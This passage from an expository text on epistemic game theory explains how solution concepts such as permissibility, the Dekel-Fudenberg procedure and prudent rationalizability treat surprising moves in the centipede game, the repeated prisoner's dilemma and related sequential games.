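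- Round 1 deletes Carol's continuing, which is weakly dominated.
- Round 2 deletes Bob's continuing, because he must consider Carol's continuing infinitely unlikely whatever Ann has done.
- Round 3 deletes Ann's continuing, because she expects Bob to stop.

Asheim and Brunnschweiler prove that this version always gives the backward induction strategies if each player moves only once and no player is indifferent between different outcomes she can bring about. If someone moves more than once, as Ann does in the original game, it may also allow other outcomes. The published version calls the surviving strategies independently permissible.

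This distinction seems reasonable, since people do learn about a person's future behaviour from her past behaviour. Experiments could test whether people actually make it, but Asheim and Brunnschweiler knew of none that compared the two games.

### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Dekel and Fudenberg found the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. Suppose that in each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

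In every Nash equilibrium, the players defect throughout. Iterated admissibility gives the same result, because it deletes cooperation in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on. The Dekel-Fudenberg procedure also deletes all plans to cooperate in the last round. If there are only two rounds, a player's first-round choice then can't affect the second round, so cooperating in the first round is strictly worse than defecting, and only defection in both rounds survives.

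With three rounds, cooperation becomes possible. Bob can plan to defect in the first and third rounds, and to cooperate in the second only if Ann cooperated in the first. If Ann defects at the start, this plan gives Bob the same payoff as constant defection, so constant defection does not strictly dominate it. Ann can exploit the plan by cooperating once and then defecting twice. She gets 0, 4 and 1, a total of 5, whereas constant defection would give her 3.

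Dekel and Fudenberg give Bob a reason to respond to Ann's cooperation in this way by introducing a small doubt about her payoffs. She might be a "crazy" type who cooperates in the first two rounds and cooperates in the third if Bob cooperated in the second. If she is, cooperating in the second round lowers Bob's payoff by 1 immediately but raises it by 3 in the last round. If she is instead about to defect twice, it only lowers his payoff by 1. He should therefore cooperate if, after seeing her cooperate, he thinks the crazy type has a probability above 1/3.

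The players' expectations are inconsistent. Bob cooperates because he thinks Ann's first move reveals a crazy type, while an ordinary Ann makes that move because she expects him to think so. If he knew how often ordinary Anns did this, he would treat the move as weaker evidence. Dekel and Fudenberg use this to explain why the same doubt has little effect in a Nash equilibrium, where expectations are correct. If the crazy type has a prior probability of 1 per cent, then by Bayes' rule Ann's behaviour can raise Bob's estimate to 1/3 in at most 3 per cent of plays. Permissibility sets no such limit, because Ann may be certain that Bob will respond, however rarely he expects to do so.

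### Explaining surprising moves as rational

One of two ways to keep Bob from continuing in the three-move game is to make him trust Ann's future choices whatever she has done so far. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, show that in Aumann's framework, backward induction requires players to know that everyone is rational at later moves, but not that everyone was rational at earlier ones. Bob may then conclude that Ann has just blundered and still count on her to choose well next time. Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, defends the contrary view that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward induction strategies after someone has departed from them.

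The other way is to require Bob to look for a rational explanation of what Ann has done. Dekel and Fudenberg's theory lets a surprised player doubt the opponent's payoffs even when a simpler explanation is available. They mention a possible extension in which the player would first consider whether she had misjudged the opponent's beliefs, and would doubt the payoffs only if different beliefs could not explain the move.

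Prudent rationalizability works in this way. Heifetz and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for games where players may be unaware of some moves, and De Vito restates it as conditions on beliefs for games without unawareness. A player must cautiously believe that the opponent's strategy is in a given set, and must keep doing so after each move as long as some strategy in the set is consistent with what she has seen.

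In the three-move game, the first set leaves out only Ann's plan to continue twice. If Ann continues, her plan to continue and then stop is still consistent with that set. Bob must therefore consider that plan infinitely more likely than the plan to continue twice, so he stops. Ann expects this and stops at once.

Her continuing would then contradict the final set, which contains only "stop at once", but not the first, so Bob falls back on the first. He concludes that Ann is rational and cautious but has misjudged him. This is why De Vito's conditions include every earlier set. Together, the conditions express what Pierpaolo Battigalli called the best rationalization principle, that players credit each other with as much strategic sophistication as past behaviour allows. De Vito proves that, in every round, the surviving strategies are those of iterated admissibility.

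The principle is most convincing when a player had to give up a payoff to make a surprising move. Brandenburger (2002), in *The Power of Paradox*, describes a game in which Ann can stop at once, giving both players 2. If she continues, Bob can stop, giving both 1, or hand the move back to Ann, who then chooses whether both get 0 or 3. Backward induction leads to 3 for both.

Permissibility excludes only Ann's plan to continue and then choose 0. It still allows her to stop at once, because Bob may take her continuing as a sign that she will choose 0, and therefore stop. That interpretation is hard to accept, because by continuing Ann gives up a certain payoff of 2, which makes sense only if she hopes for 3. Under prudent rationalizability, Bob must prefer that explanation, so he continues and both get 3.

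The case is less clear in the centipede game, where the rational explanation is that Ann is counting on Bob to misread her. Bob may think it more likely that she was careless. She may also want him to have more money, as some of Healy's subjects wanted their opponents to.
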